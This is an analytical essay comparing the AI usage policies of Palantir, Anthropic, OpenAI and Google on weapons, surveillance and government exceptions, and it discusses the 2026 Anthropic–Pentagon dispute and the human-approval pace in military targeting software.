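Two of the three largest American labs revised their policies in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), its new version took effect on 12 November and mostly clarifies existing rules, with examples drawn from a year of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and still carried that date in October 2026, according to *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) from the policy archive ConductAtlas. Google's help page with nearly the same title, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, covers enforcement.

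In the table, "unknown" means that the answer depends on Palantir's Use Case Restrictions or AIP Addendum.

| Subject | Palantir | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans ITAR activities by default; otherwise unknown | Bans designing, making or testing weapons, and software for targeting or fire control | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones | Does not name weapons; bans content that facilitates violence |
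| Surveillance | Must be legal; otherwise unknown | Bans tracking people without consent, predictive policing and "battlefield management" | Bans monitoring or profiling people through their private data without authorisation | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent |
| High-stakes decisions about people | Must be legal; otherwise unknown | Requires qualified human review and disclosure; bans suggesting whom to investigate, arrest or sentence | Requires human review, including in migration and law enforcement | Requires human supervision where a decision could materially harm someone's rights |
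| Political manipulation | Bans fraud and misrepresentation; otherwise unknown | Bans deceptive campaigns, fake accounts and voter suppression | Bans all political campaigning and lobbying, as well as election interference | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |
| Cyberattacks | Bans attacks on the service and sending malicious code through it; otherwise unknown | Bans unauthorised hacking and malware; security professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards | Bans malicious cyber activity and unsolicited safety testing | Bans content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption |
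| Exceptions for governments | A signed document can vary the rules | Contracts with some governments can tailor the limits | Approves national security and police uses case by case | None specific to governments; a general one where public benefit outweighs harm |
| Enforcement | Customer monitors; Palantir can suspend or terminate | Anthropic monitors; it can warn, throttle, suspend or terminate | OpenAI monitors and can withdraw access; users can appeal | Google uses automated and human review; repeated violations can restrict an account; users can appeal |

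The labs forbid many things that are legal, whereas Palantir's Terms, apart from the linked pages, mostly require customers to obey the law. A police force in a country that permits predictive policing would satisfy Section 4.1 of the Terms and still break Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also draws a fine line in immigration cases. Claude may help to determine someone's asylum status if a qualified person reviews the recommendation, but it may not suggest whom to detain. If ELITE ran on Claude under the public policy, ICE would very probably be in breach however lawful its data sharing was. (Neither Palantir nor EFF identifies a model behind ELITE.)

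One of OpenAI's new rules may apply to Palantir itself. OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that let third parties "directly access" its models, but not for applications that use a model to power their own features. An AIP tool that summarises contracts looks like such an application, but the Foundry endpoints that customers' developers use to call OpenAI's models look much more like direct access. Palantir may well already have approval in its contract with OpenAI.

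A long list of bans does not make a lab strict in practice. Kevin Klyman compared thirty developers' policies for Stanford CRFM in 2024 and counted 69 prohibited uses in Anthropic's and 46 in OpenAI's, but only seven of the thirty policies named weapons and seven named surveillance. He also warned that companies in a restricted industry could negotiate permissive private contracts while regulators and the public still believed the published policy applied. Anthropic and OpenAI now say publicly that they make exceptions for governments, but readers of their policies still cannot tell which governments have them or for what.

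### Does knowing the customer justify shorter rules?

Palantir has a reasonable explanation for having fewer rules. A lab offers a general-purpose model to almost anyone who opens an account, so it has to consider scammers, stalkers and teenagers. Palantir licenses software to organisations named on an Order Form, and says it vets them first. The most common bans in Klyman's study were on misinformation and harassment, each found in 26 of the 30 policies, and a hospital or car manufacturer has little reason to buy Foundry for either.

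The explanation works less well for surveillance, weapons and decisions about people, because organisations do these things deliberately and often lawfully. Palantir uses vetting to decide whether it wants a customer, but an analyst who joins that customer three years later won't learn from it which uses are prohibited. A government agency can also pass vetting under one administration and get very different instructions from the next. Palantir's reviews of new uses help with this, but outsiders cannot see the results.

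OpenAI reviews national security customers individually and also publishes limits that apply to the ones it accepts. Its principles for these partnerships, released in July 2026, rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgment, whoever the partner is. They describe eligibility as "only a threshold for engagement". OpenAI's approach counts against the idea that a supplier who knows its customers doesn't need public rules.

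Palantir could fairly object that the labs' public rules are weaker than they look, since the exceptions are private. But under a public ban, a customer still has to ask for an exception and the lab has to grant it. Knowing its customers therefore justifies Palantir in leaving out most rules about content, but is a much weaker reason for not addressing the uses that matter most to outsiders. Palantir may already address those uses in the Use Case Restrictions. If so, it could answer much of this criticism by putting those restrictions in the contract itself.

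### What governs a defence customer?

The standard Terms exclude ITAR activities and Controlled Unclassified Information unless a signed document allows them, so much military work needs negotiated terms. An American agency may start with the federal licence sold through Carahsoft. In that case, the agency's order is the most likely place for any limit on targeting or surveillance.

OpenAI has published part of its own contract with the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. The contract is one example of negotiated limits on military use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines", which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argued that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, and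 criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies.

The contract language is looser than the red lines. In the extract reposted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The ban on letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where a law, a regulation or the department's rules already require human control. That clause also makes a breach of the department's own policy a breach of contract, which gives OpenAI a remedy it would otherwise lack. Whether the department could loosen the limit by rewriting its policy depends on the rest of the contract. The extract cites one directive by its 2023 date, so the parties may have meant to fix at least some of the rules.

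OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) extends the July principles to this existing work. The principles do not rule out targeting, but they call for "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate substantial parts of it. They do not require a person to approve every action, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration.

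Palantir's public position leaves more to the customer. Its British defence lead, Polly Scully, told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that a human remains in the loop, but that the system can be "adaptable to the requirement of the military". Janes understood from its conversations with Palantir that parts of the platform behind the company's military software, the Maven Smart System, can be automated until the only human step left is to approve a target. The software then connects the sensor that found the target to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval through a phone or tablet link.

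The value of such an approval depends partly on how long the person has to think. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take fifty people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. That is about 14 seconds per strike, compared with about four person-hours under the old method, assuming a forty-hour week.

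Sankar argued that AI does not pick the targets and that targeting is a process. He was also talking about planning, so other officers may spend longer on each strike before anyone fires. Even so, OpenAI warns in its principles that human reviewers may defer to a system's outputs or "lack the bandwidth to assess them", and 14 seconds is little time for an assessment. A rule that only requires a human in the loop would permit this pace, though it might violate a rule that requires meaningful judgment.

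### Claude inside Palantir's software

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whose limits apply when a lab's model runs inside Palantir's software. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, Mathews (2026) reports that Anthropic partnered with Palantir in 2024 to offer Claude to the Defense Department. Palantir became the department's main channel for using Claude. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Mathews. In 2025 Anthropic also began working with the department directly.

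The two sides disagree about how the dispute started. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, alleged that Palantir told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir or any other partner, beyond routine technical matters. If Michael is right, Anthropic had to ask how the military had used its models, which would fit the fact that model providers can see little of AIP customers' prompts.

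By late February the argument was about safeguards Anthropic wanted against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused them, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened many of the company's commercial relationships, and Anthropic sued. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) dates the designation to 27 February.

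These demands were much narrower than Anthropic's public rules. Its current policy bans targeting software and battlefield management, and Claude could hardly have been part of Maven under those terms. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its limits for governments and had probably done so here, so the Pentagon was rejecting the limits that remained after Anthropic had already made large concessions.

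Two courts have since reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear that case, The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

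The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But any lab needs some such ability to enforce its usage policy, whether by training the model to refuse or by cutting off access. If other courts follow this reasoning, a lab may count as a dangerous supplier because it can enforce its policy against the military.

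"It's already been replaced," Sankar said on 11 October of the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's AI, adding that the change had no operational impact. According to Stan, he listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models (which anyone can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Palantir has an interest in this account, since Sankar also said that the ability to switch models was driving its commercial growth. The account may still be true, at least for the tasks Claude was doing.

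Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but it could not stop the Pentagon from doing the same work with another model. Palantir's platform makes that easier because the people who build an application choose its model. Each model developer sets its own terms, so the people choosing the model are also, to some extent, choosing the rules. OpenAI applies its principles to its own Pentagon partnership, but neither the principles nor the partnership announcement mentions Palantir, and it is unclear how the principles would work inside Maven. Nvidia could not switch off a copy of Nemotron that the military had already downloaded.

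### Karp's line between war and home

Karp sides with the Pentagon on military use. He told Mathews that the department should have "wide license" because China, Russia and Iran will build these systems and use them against Americans anyway. If he knew they wouldn't, he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints. But he is "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and he suggested that Silicon Valley form a consortium to impose them on itself. He said that, to his knowledge, the Pentagon has no plans for mass surveillance of Americans.

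The argument about adversaries is serious for autonomous weapons, where a slower army might lose. It has little bearing on domestic surveillance, because a ban on spying on Americans gives China no battlefield advantage. If the Pentagon has no plans for such surveillance, Anthropic's first limit would have hardly restricted it in practice.

The better objection to Anthropic concerns who should decide how governments use AI. OpenAI argues that it should be accountable democratic institutions rather than "a small group of private actors". Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also vague, and a general would not want to learn during a war that a supplier interprets them differently. Anthropic's policy aims to keep its products from contributing to real-world harm, and the two limits serve that aim even where the law doesn't restrict a use. The two positions are closer than they sound, because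 OpenAI supports legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance but set its own red lines without waiting for a law. Until legislators act, contracts are one of the few ways to set binding limits.

Karp's own distinction is hard to find in Palantir's contract. Outside the pages they link to, the Terms contain no special limits for domestic agencies, even though ICE is a customer. Palantir could write such limits into its next contract with a domestic agency without needing a consortium.

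Palantir has recently put more emphasis on protecting civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), published on 18 November, described this focus and connected it to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Five weeks earlier, a CBS interviewer had asked Sankar about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Neither Section 4 nor Section 5.3 of the Terms mentions civilians, so a military customer would take on a duty to protect them only if the linked restrictions or its negotiated terms included one.
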